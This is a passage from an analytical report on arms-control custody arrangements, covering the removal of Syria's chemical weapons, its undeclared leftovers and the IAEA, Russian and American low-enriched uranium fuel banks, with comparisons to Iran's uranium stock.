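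By December the public argument was more about enrichment than about the existing stock. The Jerusalem Post's *Guterres says Iran-US war can end if Hormuz reopens* reported that on 5 December the outgoing UN secretary-general, António Guterres, suggested that Iran could reopen Hormuz in return for American acceptance of its right to civilian enrichment. The next day Iran's mission in Vienna said that no binding treaty set a 3 percent ceiling on enrichment, according to the state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran mission rejects arbitrary caps on ‘inalienable’ right to enrichment* (2026). Such a bargain could end the war without moving the existing uranium, which is enough for ten bombs.

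Iran could hand over or dilute the uranium in stages, with some relief for each, much as it proposed in 2009, so that neither side would have to risk everything at once. But once Iran had given up nine-tenths of the stock, the remaining 44 kg would still be enough for one bomb and would take no longer to enrich than before. The United States would therefore get most of the reassurance from the last batch, which Iran would have the most reason to keep. It would make sense to hold back a large share of the relief until that last batch, and to have inspectors establish how much uranium survived before the first batch moves.

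## The removal of Syria's chemical weapons and what was left behind

Syria agreed to give up its chemical arsenal in 2013 when the United States had only threatened to bomb it, whereas Iran has refused to send its enriched uranium abroad even after two bombing campaigns. Between January and June 2014, during Syria's civil war, ships carried almost 1,200 tonnes of chemicals out of the port of Latakia, and other countries destroyed them. But the Syrian government had not given up everything. In April 2017 one of its aircraft dropped a bomb containing sarin, a nerve agent, on the town of Khan Shaykhun, and in 2026 inspectors found undeclared bombs of the same type.

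### Ghouta and the threat of force

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin struck Ghouta, an opposition-held area on the edge of Damascus. In his *Address to the Nation on the Situation in Syria*, Obama (2013) said the attack had killed more than a thousand people, including hundreds of children. A UN team was already in Syria investigating earlier allegations of chemical weapons use. It found that nearly all the patients it tested had been exposed to sarin, as had the rocket fragments it collected, but its mandate did not include naming the attacker.

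The American, British and French governments blamed the forces of President Bashar al-Assad, who blamed the insurgents. Mauroni's *Eliminating Syria's Chemical Weapons*, a U.S. Department of Defense study, found no evidence that the insurgents could have made that much sarin or had the weapons to deliver it.

Obama decided on a limited strike to deter Assad from using chemical weapons again, and asked Congress to approve it. On 10 September he asked congressional leaders to postpone the vote, because Russia had signalled that it would join in pressing Assad to give up the weapons. He credited Russia's willingness partly to "the credible threat of U.S. military action".

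The threat was less certain than that phrase suggests. The British parliament had already voted against joining a strike, and Obama might well have lost the vote in Congress. But there is good evidence that the threat mattered. According to Mauroni, Senator Richard Lugar had suggested before Ghouta that the United States and Russia eliminate Syria's stockpile together. Russian officials turned him down, saying that Syria had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. They proposed much the same idea once American strikes looked likely, and Syria then joined the convention.

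Mauroni also raises the possibility that Assad ordered the attack as a gamble, knowing that he could offer his arsenal in return for safety if the world reacted strongly. If so, a state could gain by making its stockpile more frightening before giving it up. However, Syrian message traffic suggests that the commanders had not expected so many casualties. That fits a plan to provoke a crisis less well than it fits a smaller attack that went further than they intended.

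### Terms without an American promise

The United States and Russia agreed on an outline in Geneva on 14 September 2013. The text, in the OPCW's *Framework for Elimination of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013), gave Syria a week to list its chemicals, munitions and sites. It called for inspectors to have the right to enter any site and for the whole arsenal to be gone by the middle of 2014. Tom Countryman, a State Department official at the time, later described the nine-month deadline as "exactly on the borderline of being technically feasible and utterly insane".

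On 27 September the OPCW's Executive Council, a group of 41 member states, turned the outline into obligations. Under the OPCW's *Destruction of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013), Syria had to submit a full declaration within 30 days and destroy its production and mixing equipment by 1 November. Inspectors would visit any site that another member state named, unless the director-general thought the visit unwarranted. If he reported delays or a lack of cooperation, the Council would meet within 24 hours.

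The UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2118 the same evening. The full text is in the United Nations' *Security Council Requires Scheduled Destruction of Syria’s Chemical Weapons* (2013). The resolution bound Syria to the OPCW's decision, and its tenth paragraph authorised UN members to "acquire, control, transport, transfer and destroy" Syria's chemical weapons. This was necessary because the Convention forbids its members to acquire chemical weapons from anyone, even to destroy them.

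In paragraph 21 of Resolution 2118, the UN Security Council decided to impose measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers sanctions and military force, if Syria did not comply or if anyone in Syria used chemical weapons. The United States and Russia interpreted this differently on the night it was adopted. John Kerry, the US secretary of state, told the Council that non-compliance would lead to Chapter VII measures. Sergey Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, stressed that the resolution itself allowed no coercion and that violations would have to be "100 per cent proven".

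In practice, Lavrov was closer to the truth, because the Council would have needed a second resolution to punish Syria, and Russia, Assad's ally, could veto it. Two years later, the negotiators of the Iran deal reversed the effect of a veto, so that it would bring sanctions back instead of blocking them.

Syria's reward, as Mauroni describes the bargain, was to escape an attack, but neither the framework nor the resolution contained an American promise not to strike. On the day of the framework, Obama (2013) said in *Statement on the Framework Agreement Between Russia and the United States* that the United States "remains prepared to act" if diplomacy failed. Syria was therefore relying on an unwritten assurance, and it received no payment or sanctions relief.

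The Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russian Joint Framework for Elimination of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013) argued that Assad had little choice but to give up his chemical weapons, because he could no longer use them and would otherwise face strikes backed by the Security Council as well as the United States. But Assad went on using chemical weapons, and the Security Council never backed a strike.

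### Why the chemicals left the country

A state that joins the Convention normally destroys its weapons on its own territory and at its own expense. Syria said it could not afford to build a plant, and the United States could not legally pay for one because it had listed Syria as a state sponsor of terrorism. Any plant in Syria would also have been in a war zone.

Someone else could also have captured the chemicals. Mauroni reports that American officials worried about the Islamic State (ISIS) and al-Qaeda, and feared that Assad might turn to a mass chemical attack if he was losing. According to the framework, shipping out as much as possible would give the most effective control. Removal would protect against theft as well as use by the Syrian government, whereas in North Korea and Iran outsiders had worried mainly about what the government itself would do.

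Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Only 20 tonnes, all mustard agent, were a finished weapon. Another 580 tonnes were a main ingredient of sarin, and the remaining 700 were other ingredients and industrial chemicals. Syria also declared 23 sites and 1,230 unfilled bombs and warheads. It declared no finished sarin, because its army apparently mixed nerve agents shortly before use. This practice made the arsenal much easier to export, since most of it was liquid in bulk containers and none was inside a live munition.

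On 15 November, the OPCW's *Detailed Requirements for the Destruction of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013) set the rules of custody. Syria would own the chemicals until they were destroyed, wherever that took place, but it would have no possession, jurisdiction or control over them once they had left its territory. Countries that carried or destroyed the chemicals would not count as possessors of chemical weapons, and they had to make it easier for Syrian representatives to observe the work.

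Under the 2010 plan to store Iran's uranium in Turkey, Iran would also have kept title to its material, and with it the right to demand the material back. Syria had no such right, and its chemicals could leave custody only by being destroyed, so the arrangement was custody but not escrow. The clause that left ownership with Syria probably served the states that helped more than it served Syria, since a state that took title to the chemicals might have taken on the legal duties of a country with its own arsenal.

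### A ship, because no country would take them

When the Executive Council approved these rules, it did not know where the destruction would happen. In the autumn of 2013 the United States asked Italy, Jordan, France, Belgium, Norway, Russia and Germany, among others, to host the operation. All of them declined, though several had long experience of destroying chemical weapons. Mauroni attributes the refusals more to public opinion than to the actual risk.

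Albania looked more promising because it had destroyed 16 tonnes of its own chemical agents in 2006 and 2007 with American help, and its ambassador to the UN indicated in mid-October that it might accept Syria's. The prime minister refused about a month later, citing public fears about health and the environment.

The United States then decided to do the work at sea, which was possible only because it had started preparing before there was any agreement. Officials had worried since 2012 that they might have to deal with Syria's stockpile if the government collapsed, and the US Army had designed a neutralisation plant that it could ship overseas and set up within ten days. It first demonstrated the plant in late June 2013, two months before the Ghouta attack.

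Engineers installed two of these plants on the *Cape Ray*, a government-owned cargo ship. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA) got the order to use a ship in November 2013, and the *Cape Ray* was on its way to the Mediterranean by the end of January. No country had been willing to take North Korea's fuel rods either, and they stayed in North Korea. But Syria's chemicals could go to international waters, where no government had to persuade its voters to accept them.

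The chemicals changed hands several times:

| Stage | Who held the chemicals | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Storage, packing and road transport | Syrian government | From 12 storage sites to Latakia |
| First sea voyage | Danish and Norwegian cargo ships | From Latakia to Italy, Finland, Britain and the United States |
| Transfer of the 600 tonnes bound for the *Cape Ray* | Danish ship, then American ship | Gioia Tauro, in southern Italy |
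| Neutralisation | United States, aboard the *Cape Ray* | The Mediterranean |
| Final destruction of waste and remaining chemicals | Commercial and government plants | Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States |

Syria packed the chemicals and drove them to the coast, with training from the OPCW and vehicles from Russia. The Danish ship *Ark Futura* and the Norwegian ship *Taiko* waited at Cyprus while cargo built up at Latakia. Together they entered the port about 20 times, for a few hours each time, while all other work there stopped. Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Russian warships protected them. The *Cape Ray* kept away from Syria because it carried American military personnel and looked like a warship, so Denmark and Norway acted as go-betweens for the American and Syrian governments, which had nearly gone to war.

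The *Ark Futura* passed its most dangerous cargo to the *Cape Ray* in early July. The American crew worked around the clock in 12-hour shifts and neutralised 600 tonnes in 42 days, while OPCW inspectors watched through video cameras. The process left about 6,200 tonnes of liquid waste, which plants in Germany and Finland burned.

Mauroni reports that Syria declared 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and committed to destroying 130 of them at home, which left 1,170 to be shipped abroad. By his count, the *Cape Ray* destroyed 600 tonnes and plants on land received another 567 directly from Syria, for a total of 1,167. Because the two totals nearly match, inspectors could be confident that nearly everything Syria had declared reached its destination, but this kind of accounting cannot detect a chemical that Syria never declared.

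### Missed deadlines

Syria met the first important deadline. *Watchdog Says All Syria's Chemical-Weapons Facilities Destroyed* (2013) reported on 31 October that the OPCW had verified the destruction of all declared production and mixing equipment. Inspectors had visited 21 of the 23 sites. The other two were too dangerous to reach, but Syria had reportedly moved their equipment to sites inspectors could visit.

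The schedule slipped after that:

| Task | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ship out mustard agent and the main nerve-agent ingredients | 31 December 2013 | The first cargo of any kind left on 7 January 2014 |
| Ship out the other chemicals | 5 February 2014 | The last cargo left on 23 June 2014 |
| Destroy the most dangerous chemicals abroad | 31 March 2014 | The *Cape Ray* finished on 17 August 2014 |
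| Destroy the rest abroad | 30 June 2014 | A plant in Texas had destroyed the last cylinders by early January 2016 |

The *Cape Ray* reached Spain on 13 February and waited there for four and a half months, more than three times as long as the neutralisation took. The OPCW-UN Joint Mission, which oversaw the operation in Syria, counted 72.3 percent of the chemicals as removed or destroyed by 16 April. The last 7.2 percent left Syria only on 23 June (OPCW-UN Joint Mission, 2014).

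Deccan Chronicle's *Syria's declared chemical arms 100 percent destroyed* attributed the delays to both stalling by Assad's government and the civil war. The two are hard to separate, because Syria controlled the convoys and could always cite the fighting. The final delay occurred because the firm in Texas needed a technical solution for treating some of the cylinders.

Syria was not punished for the delays. The OPCW's decision set no penalty for missing any of its dates, and the director-general could propose later dates for some of them. On the day of the last shipment, Ahmet Üzümcü, then the OPCW's director-general, acknowledged the delays in *OPCW announces final CW shipment out of Syria* (2014) but judged that Syria's cooperation had been "commensurate with the requirements". He also pointed out that no one had previously removed an entire arsenal of this kind from a country in civil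 war.

Twelve production facilities were still standing, seven of them aircraft hangars and five underground. The Joint Mission's mandate ended that September, and the OPCW continued the work alone.

### Who paid

Syria told the other members of the Convention that it could not pay for destruction abroad, so the OPCW set up a trust fund for voluntary contributions. Britain pledged $3 million on the night of the Security Council vote, and the European Union gave about $25 million. The OPCW spent $50 million to $55 million on its contracts with two waste companies.

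The United States contributed the most. Mauroni lists $150 million from a programme that helps other states get rid of dangerous weapons, about $60 million from the US Army's own chemical disposal budget, and $35 million to build and test the neutralisation plants. Some of these sums may overlap. Mauroni cites an estimate of $400 million to $500 million for the whole operation, which comes to between $300,000 and $400,000 for each tonne Syria declared.

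The counterparties were thus paying for their own reassurance, as Norway did on a much smaller scale when it bought uranium for Iran. This made sense because Syria was nearly bankrupt and had little wish to disarm, but it also meant that Syria had no money in the operation to lose if it cheated.

### Gaps in the declaration

In the same statement of 23 June 2014, Üzümcü said he hoped to "conclude soon" the work of clarifying parts of Syria's declaration. The OPCW had formed a Declaration Assessment Team for this work that April. Its experts interviewed Syrian officials, took samples and compared the results with what Syria had declared. Over the next ten years they raised 26 issues and settled only seven. Syria amended its declaration repeatedly, often after the team confronted it with evidence.

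In June 2015, Al Arabiya's *All Syria chemical weapons effluent destroyed* (2015) reported that inspectors had found traces of sarin and of VX, another nerve agent. Mauroni describes them as traces of the agents' ingredients, found at a military research site that Syria had not declared. Either finding would suggest that Syria's declaration was incomplete.

The inspectors had a right to enter any site in Syria, but this was of limited use when they did not know where to go. They also depended on the government for security, escorts and documents. Because of the civil war, officials could plausibly say that a road was unsafe or that fighting had destroyed a file, much as Iran can now blame bombing for any missing uranium.

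Mauroni reports that some analysts thought Syria had withheld 10 to 15 percent of its stockpile. If the 1,300 tonnes it declared were the rest, Syria kept about 145 to 230 tonnes. That estimate is very uncertain, and Mauroni acknowledges that some omissions might have come from disagreement about what Syria had to declare. The amount matters less than it would with uranium, because even a small quantity of nerve agent can kill many people, while a few kilograms of enriched uranium are not enough to make a bomb.

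### Attacks during and after the removal

Syria did not have to declare its chlorine because the chemical is widely used in businesses and homes, as The Jordan Times explained in 2014. Using it as a weapon still breaks the Convention. In 2016, UN investigators held the Syrian government responsible for chlorine attacks on the towns of Talmenes in April 2014 and Sarmin in March 2015.

The attack on Talmenes took place while Syria was still delivering its declared chemicals to Latakia. An OPCW team investigating reports of chlorine use came under attack on 27 May 2014 but still obtained evidence that someone had used the gas as a weapon. When the last cargo left a month later, the Syrian government called its departure "further evidence that Syria adheres to its international commitments" (quoted in The Moscow Times, 2014).

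Shipping chemicals out of Syria could not have prevented the chlorine attacks, because Syria needed chlorine for ordinary purposes such as treating water and could easily have bought more. The same cannot be said of the sarin attacks. On 4 April 2017 an aircraft bombed Khan Shaykhun, in Idlib province, killing more than 80 people and injuring hundreds. A joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW concluded that October that the Syrian government was responsible and that the sarin had most likely been made with an ingredient from Syria's original stockpile. Laboratories could compare the sarin with that stockpile because the OPCW had samples of the chemicals Syria had handed over.

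The removal therefore helped investigators identify the culprit, but it had missed some of that ingredient and some of the bombs that could carry sarin. Syria denied using chemical weapons, and Russia rejected the findings.

### A slow and light penalty

In Resolution 2118, the Security Council had promised to impose measures under Chapter VII for any use of chemical weapons. In February 2017, Russia and China vetoed sanctions that Western governments had proposed over the earlier attacks. That autumn, Russia also blocked an extension of the joint investigation, ending the UN's role in identifying attackers.

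In June 2018 the OPCW's member states voted by a majority to let the organisation name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Its new investigation team reported in April 2020 that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017, two with sarin and one with chlorine. The Executive Council then gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and the places where it had made and stored them. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the member states suspended its rights to vote and hold office in the OPCW, the first time any member had lost those rights.

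The risk of losing its vote at the OPCW was a weak restraint on a government fighting for survival, and Syria lost that vote only four years after the Khan Shaykhun attack. The suspension did almost nothing to make Assad's government regret the attack. But 87 member states had voted to punish Syria for breaking the Convention, with 15 against, and a later Syrian government had rights it could seek to recover.

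Military force was a much heavier penalty. Three days after Khan Shaykhun, the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the air base it believed the attacking aircraft had flown from. In April 2018 it struck again, with Britain and France, after a chlorine attack on the town of Douma. The Security Council approved neither strike. No OPCW report published before Assad's fall confirmed a sarin attack after Khan Shaykhun. The first strike may therefore have deterred the use of nerve agents, though it clearly did not deter the use of chlorine.

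Some invented figures may explain the difference. Suppose an American strike would do Assad's government 100 units of harm, and a chemical attack on a rebel town would bring it 10 units of benefit. The threat deters him only if he thinks the chance of a strike is above 10 percent. After more than a thousand deaths at Ghouta, he must have thought it was much higher. But in 2014, after Obama had held back from striking even over Ghouta, Assad could reasonably guess that the chance of a strike over a chlorine attack with a few victims was below 10 percent.

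### What inspectors found after Assad fell

Assad fled to Russia in December 2024 when insurgents took Damascus. Within days, Israel bombed suspected chemical weapons sites to keep their contents from extremists, and may have destroyed evidence. The new government under Ahmad al-Sharaa promised to cooperate with the OPCW, whose inspectors began visiting sites in March 2025. The OPCW believed more than 100 sites might be connected with the old programme, compared with the 23 Syria had declared in 2013.

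The largest known find came in May 2026. *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability* (Hammoud, 2026) reports that an OPCW team found dozens of chemical munitions that Syria had never declared, including aerial bombs of the type used at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun and rockets of the type used at Ghouta. The team also found chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents about the programme. Much of the published detail comes from SANA, the Syrian state news agency, which has an interest in exposing the old government and praising the new one, but the main claims rest on OPCW statements.

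Syria then amended its declaration to add a production facility, two storage facilities, empty munitions and a chemical used in making nerve agents. In August the OPCW verified that Syria had destroyed 42 of the bombs, the first destruction of chemical weapons it had verified in the country since 2014. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) and Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) both give the figure of 42.

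On 23 November Raed al-Saleh, the minister in charge, announced that Syria had destroyed a first chemical missile under OPCW verification (Shatta 2026, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*). It may have been one of the rockets found in May, because Arabic uses the same word for "missile" and "rocket". The next day Sabrina Dallafior, the OPCW's director-general, told member states that a team had identified more suspected equipment early that month (Ibrahim 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). The search is therefore unfinished, and nobody has published an estimate of how much is left.

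The 42 bombs are few compared with the 1,230 munitions Syria declared in 2013, but the find matters mainly because of the type of bomb. It supports earlier investigations' conclusion that the government had kept the means to deliver sarin, and it makes Assad's denials even harder to believe. It does not show that Syria had hidden 10 to 15 percent of its chemicals.

This time the weapons did not have to leave the country. The main war was over, the munitions were probably empty, and the government wanted them gone. Canada, France, Germany, Qatar, Turkey, Britain and the United States had joined a Syrian-led task force in March 2026 to help. Syria destroyed the 42 bombs about three months after inspectors found them, whereas the assessment team had spent ten years trying to get honest answers from Assad's officials.

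The new government also stood to gain from honesty. Sharaa told the UN General Assembly in September that Syria had regained its full rights in the OPCW. Those rights mattered much more to him than they had to Assad, because he was trying to end Syria's isolation. Syria was also preparing the first court hearing for suspects linked to the programme, according to CNA's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026).

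### Was it a success?

Supporters of the deal can point out that just over nine months after the Geneva framework, all the chemicals Syria had declared were out of the country or destroyed. Bombing could not have done this. Obama had promised only to deter Assad and "degrade" his ability to use the weapons, and bombing a chemical depot can spread its contents over the people nearby.

ISIS took over much of eastern Syria in the summer of 2014, just as the last cargoes were leaving. OPCW investigators later concluded that ISIS had itself used chemical weapons in Syria. If the 1,300 tonnes had still been in Syrian depots, ISIS might have captured some, or Assad might have used them to stop its advance. This is probably the strongest argument for the removal, and it holds whether or not Assad was honest.

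Critics argue that Assad escaped the threat of an American strike while keeping enough chemical weapons to go on gassing people. They are right about the sarin attacks of 2017, though many attacks after 2013 used chlorine, which he would have had anyway. A complete declaration would have spared the victims at Khan Shaykhun, but probably not those at Talmenes, Sarmin or Douma.

The criticism about force is harder to answer. The deal left the United States legally as free to strike as before, and it did so in 2017 and 2018, but the deal made a strike politically much less likely while the removal was under way. The chemicals travelled in Syrian convoys under Syrian guard, and Resolution 2118 recognised the Syrian government's primary responsibility for security. An attack might have stranded hundreds of tonnes of chemicals in a war zone. Each month of delay prolonged Assad's protection, which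 gave him a reason to go slowly. Ban Ki-moon, then the UN secretary-general, had warned that the plan was "not a license to kill with conventional weapons", but nothing in it restrained Assad's use of them.

The removal was still worth doing. If the United States had bombed instead, Assad would very likely have kept most of the 1,300 tonnes as well as whatever he was hiding. The deal's weakness was that the other parties had little leverage after June 2014, because Syria had received its whole reward, the cancelled strike, before the first container left Latakia. Aid or sanctions relief, granted in stages as the assessment team closed its questions, would have given Assad some reason to answer them. But Western governments would have found it very hard to offer either to a man they had just accused of gassing children, and he might have chosen to keep the sarin anyway.

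## International fuel banks

A fuel bank is meant to reassure the country that wants to use the material, whereas outside custody in North Korea, Iran and Syria was meant to reassure other states about the owner of a dangerous material. Another party keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium (LEU) for countries with nuclear power plants, so that they need not build enrichment plants in case their suppliers stop selling to them. Some proposals for AI make a similar offer of guaranteed access to computing.

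The IAEA owns a fuel bank in Kazakhstan, and Russia and the United States each keep a reserve. There is no public record of any country drawing on them.

### From world ownership to a backup stock

The original idea was much broader. Yudin's *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2011) recounts that in March 1946 an American committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed a UN authority that would own and control all uranium deposits and all fissile material. The committee did not think inspectors could reliably police national plants. If only the authority could run dangerous plants, the existence of any national one would be a warning.

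Bernard Baruch presented a version of this plan to the UN that June, adding punishments that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first. They never agreed on the order, and the plan was not adopted.

In December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that states contribute uranium to an international agency, which would store it and share it out for peaceful uses. Article XII.A.5 of the IAEA's 1956 Statute also lets the agency require a state to deposit with it any plutonium or similar by-product beyond what the state's reactors and research need. This power covers projects that the agency assists and others where the parties ask for its safeguards. The agency must return the material promptly when the state requests it for reactors or research.

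The IAEA has the power to hold material in escrow but has never used it. Between 1978 and 1982, experts tried to design an international plutonium store based on this power, but governments could not agree how far the agency could question a request for the plutonium's return.

Interest returned in 2003, when Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's director general, called for a new approach to enrichment and reprocessing. In February 2005, an expert group he appointed set out options ranging from better commercial contracts, through supply guarantees backed by the IAEA, to joint ownership of the plants. By the end of 2007, governments, companies and one private organisation had made about a dozen proposals. Most dealt with fuel supply, which requires much less of states than giving up their plants.

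### Paying for the bank and getting it approved

In September 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a private American organisation, offered the IAEA $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett towards a stock of low-enriched uranium (LEU) that the agency would own. Laura Holgate, an NTI vice-president, told an IAEA conference that two conditions had to be met within two years. The agency had to approve the reserve, and its member states had to add $100 million or uranium of the same value.

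Raising the money took until March 2009. The United States gave $49.5 million, the European Union up to €25 million, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates $10 million each, and Norway $5 million. Approval took longer, and NTI extended its deadline three times. The IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors approved the bank on 3 December 2010 by 28 votes to none, with six abstentions, according to Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan*.

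A year earlier, eight members of the Board had voted against a similar Russian reserve. Horner's list of votes shows that none of the eight voted for the bank, which suggests that they had not been persuaded. Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and Venezuela abstained, Cuba, Egypt and Malaysia had left the Board, and Pakistan was absent.

### The host agreement

Holgate had argued that the stock should lie outside the six main supplier countries, because a backup held by a supplier would not be a true backup. Kazakhstan, which mines a great deal of uranium but does not enrich it, was the only country to offer a site by the time of the vote. Negotiations on the terms then took nearly three and a half years. Rauf (2015), who had coordinated the IAEA's work on fuel supply until 2012, attributed the delay to inexperience on both sides and to the agency's own demands.

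The two parties signed in August 2015, and the agreement took effect on 31 January 2017. The text in the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On the ratification of the Agreement between the Government of the Republic* (2016) gives the IAEA unusually strong protection for property on someone else's soil:

- The IAEA owns and controls the uranium, and Kazakhstan may not search, requisition or confiscate it.
- Outsiders need the director general's consent to enter the store, except for regulatory checks, the operator's agreed work and emergencies. The operator must record each such visit and report it.
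- The IAEA can add its own locks, seals and monitoring equipment.
- Three arbitrators settle disputes. If Kazakhstan's breach of the agreement forces the bank to leave the country, Kazakhstan pays for the move.

The IAEA pays one euro a year for storage at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Öskemen, in eastern Kazakhstan. The first ten-year term ends in January 2027 and renews automatically for another ten years unless either side has given a year's notice.

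These clauses protect the uranium from the host's courts and officials, but a government determined to seize it could still send in troops. Kazakhstan would gain little by doing so, because it has plenty of uranium of its own and no plant to enrich the material further. A seizure would also damage its reputation as an exporter.

Countries that export uranium often attach conditions, which officials call flags, such as a right to approve any later transfer. Some suppliers wanted those rights to apply to the bank as well. Rauf reports that the IAEA's staff objected because a country cut off by a supplier could hardly rely on a bank that needed the same supplier's permission. The agency insisted on buying only uranium free of such conditions.

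The IAEA signed purchase contracts for its low-enriched uranium (LEU) bank in 2018 with Orano of France and Kazatomprom, Kazakhstan's state uranium company. Orano's share reached Öskemen in October 2019 and Kazatomprom's on 10 December, bringing the stock to 90 tonnes. Rauf had suggested in 2015 that Iran give or sell its surplus LEU to the bank, but Iran sent it to Russia. RFE/RL reported that Kazakhstan came up again in 2026 as a possible holder of Iran's highly enriched uranium.

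### How a country draws fuel

The IAEA describes a withdrawal in roughly these steps:

1. A nuclear power plant loses its supply of LEU because of exceptional circumstances. Its government cannot replace it on the market, from another government or in any other way.
2. The government applies to the IAEA's director general, who decides whether it qualifies. It must have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which opens all its peaceful nuclear activities to inspection. The agency's latest annual safeguards report must have found that it diverted no declared material, and the Board must not be considering any problem with its safeguards.
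3. The government signs a supply agreement. It may use the uranium only as fuel for a power reactor, and may not enrich it further, reprocess it or pass it on unless the IAEA agrees.
4. It pays the full cost of replacing what it takes.
5. The Ulba plant prepares the cylinders, and they leave by rail for a factory that can turn the uranium into fuel. The recipient takes over ownership and liability when the uranium leaves the bank.

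The director general keeps the Board informed but does not need its approval, which matters because the country that stopped the supply may well sit on the Board. The safeguards test still allows some political interference, because a government that persuades the Board to open a safeguards case against an applicant can probably hold up the applicant's fuel, whatever the case's merits.

The model supply agreement also applies the agency's rights under Article XII.A to the uranium it supplies. On paper, the IAEA could therefore demand that the bank's small group of customers deposit surplus plutonium made from the bank's fuel. The agency never used this power in the 20th century.

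Step 3 matters more than it seems to. At each reload a reactor replaces part of its fuel, typically about a third. Rauf counts 90 tonnes as three reloads, so one reload is about 30 tonnes, a hundred times as much enriched uranium gas as Iran could keep under the 2015 deal. If all of it were at 4.95 percent, a state with its own centrifuges could further enrich it and make roughly thirty bombs. NTI first intended the bank for countries without enrichment plants, but the approved rules do not exclude countries that have them. The safeguards and the ban on further enrichment therefore have to cover that risk. It also helps that the uranium goes first to a fuel factory, which may be in another country.

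### The Russian and American reserves

Russia filled its reserve in December 2010, nine years before the IAEA's bank was ready. The Russian reserve is at Angarsk in Siberia, and Russia pays for its upkeep. When a country draws on it, the uranium goes to the port of St Petersburg. Horner explains in *IAEA Board Approves Russian Fuel Bank Plan* that Russia transfers ownership there to the IAEA, which immediately transfers it to the customer.

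The American Assured Fuel Supply began in 2005 as a promise to set aside and dilute 17.4 tonnes of surplus highly enriched uranium. The US Department of Energy owns the resulting low-enriched uranium. It sells only to American buyers, who may resell abroad, according to its notice in the Federal Register (2011).

| | IAEA bank | Russian reserve | American reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | 90 tonnes, about three reloads | 120 tonnes, two full reactor loads | About 230 tonnes, about six reloads |
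| Owner before release | IAEA | Russia | US Department of Energy |
| Trigger | Exceptional disruption, with no other source available | Disruption that is not technical or commercial | Disruption that the market cannot make good |
| Who decides | IAEA director general | IAEA director general | US energy secretary |
| Who could stop a release | The Board, by opening a safeguards case; a transit country, in breach of its promises | The Board, in the same way; Russia, in breach of its agreement | The Energy and State Departments and the nuclear regulator |

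(The official estimates of reloads rest on different assumptions about reactors, so they do not match the tonnages exactly.)

A country applying to the Russian reserve has a light burden of proof. In a chapter of Yudin's book, the Russian analyst Anton Khlopkov writes that the IAEA would accept prima facie evidence of a disruption if nothing clearly contradicted it. Russia has no legal veto because it has agreed in advance to issue the export licences. But it has the uranium, the railway and the port, so the IAEA could only complain if Russia broke its commitment.

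The American reserve gives its owner much more control over who receives the fuel. An applicant must show that the market cannot supply it and that the final user has "good nonproliferation credentials", which the notice does not define. The State Department must concur before a foreign sale, and the exporter needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. For some sales, the energy secretary must also find that the release would not harm the American uranium industry. These conditions would offer little assurance to a country that fears American pressure.

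Each national reserve is therefore least dependable for a country that its owner has cut off. A country cut off by Russia could turn to Washington, and one cut off by the United States could turn to Angarsk. The IAEA's bank comes closest to covering both cases, but it is in landlocked Kazakhstan, so its uranium must cross Russia or another neighbour such as China. The IAEA signed a transit agreement with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, in June 2015, and Russia promised not to interfere with the cargoes. That promise has not yet been tested in a shortage that Russia caused as the supplier.

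### No withdrawals so far

The Ulba plant says nobody has requested the IAEA's uranium since the bank opened, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. The IAEA still lists the stock at 90 tonnes. Neither Russia nor the United States appears to have released anything from its own reserve to a country in difficulty.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 might have changed that. Ukraine had 15 power reactors, all of Soviet design, and had long bought fuel from Russia. It had also taken a 10 percent stake in a Russian enrichment centre at Angarsk, a separate venture from the reserve. By Khlopkov's figures, that stake guaranteed Ukraine about half of one reactor's annual enrichment needs. After the invasion, Ukraine stopped buying Russian fuel and turned to the American company Westinghouse.

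No fuel bank could have helped Ukraine much. The IAEA's whole stock would have refuelled three of the country's 15 reactors once. The hardest thing to replace was the finished fuel assembly, which a factory must build to fit a particular type of reactor. All three reserves hold uranium hexafluoride or LEU that such a factory must still make into assemblies. Holgate pointed out this gap in 2006 and suggested licensing alternative manufacturers in advance, which might have helped Ukraine more than the uranium.

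The American reserve may be needed at home before any foreign country asks for it. The United States banned imports of Russian LEU in 2024, and its power to grant exceptions ends on 1 January 2028. Power Magazine reported in 2026 that the industry was preparing for a possible shortage in the late 2020s and early 2030s. American power plants are also allowed to buy from the reserve, and they need neither the State Department's agreement nor an export licence, so a shortage could leave less for the countries the reserve was first meant to reassure.

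### A second-class right to enrich?

Many developing countries saw the banks as a first step towards denying them uranium enrichment. Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, which most of them take to include enrichment. The treaty already divides its members into five states that may have nuclear weapons and the rest, which may not. A second division, between states that make fuel and states that only buy it, would leave the buyers with a right they could not use in practice. Yudin notes that some also suspected the suppliers of forming a "cartel" to corner the market.

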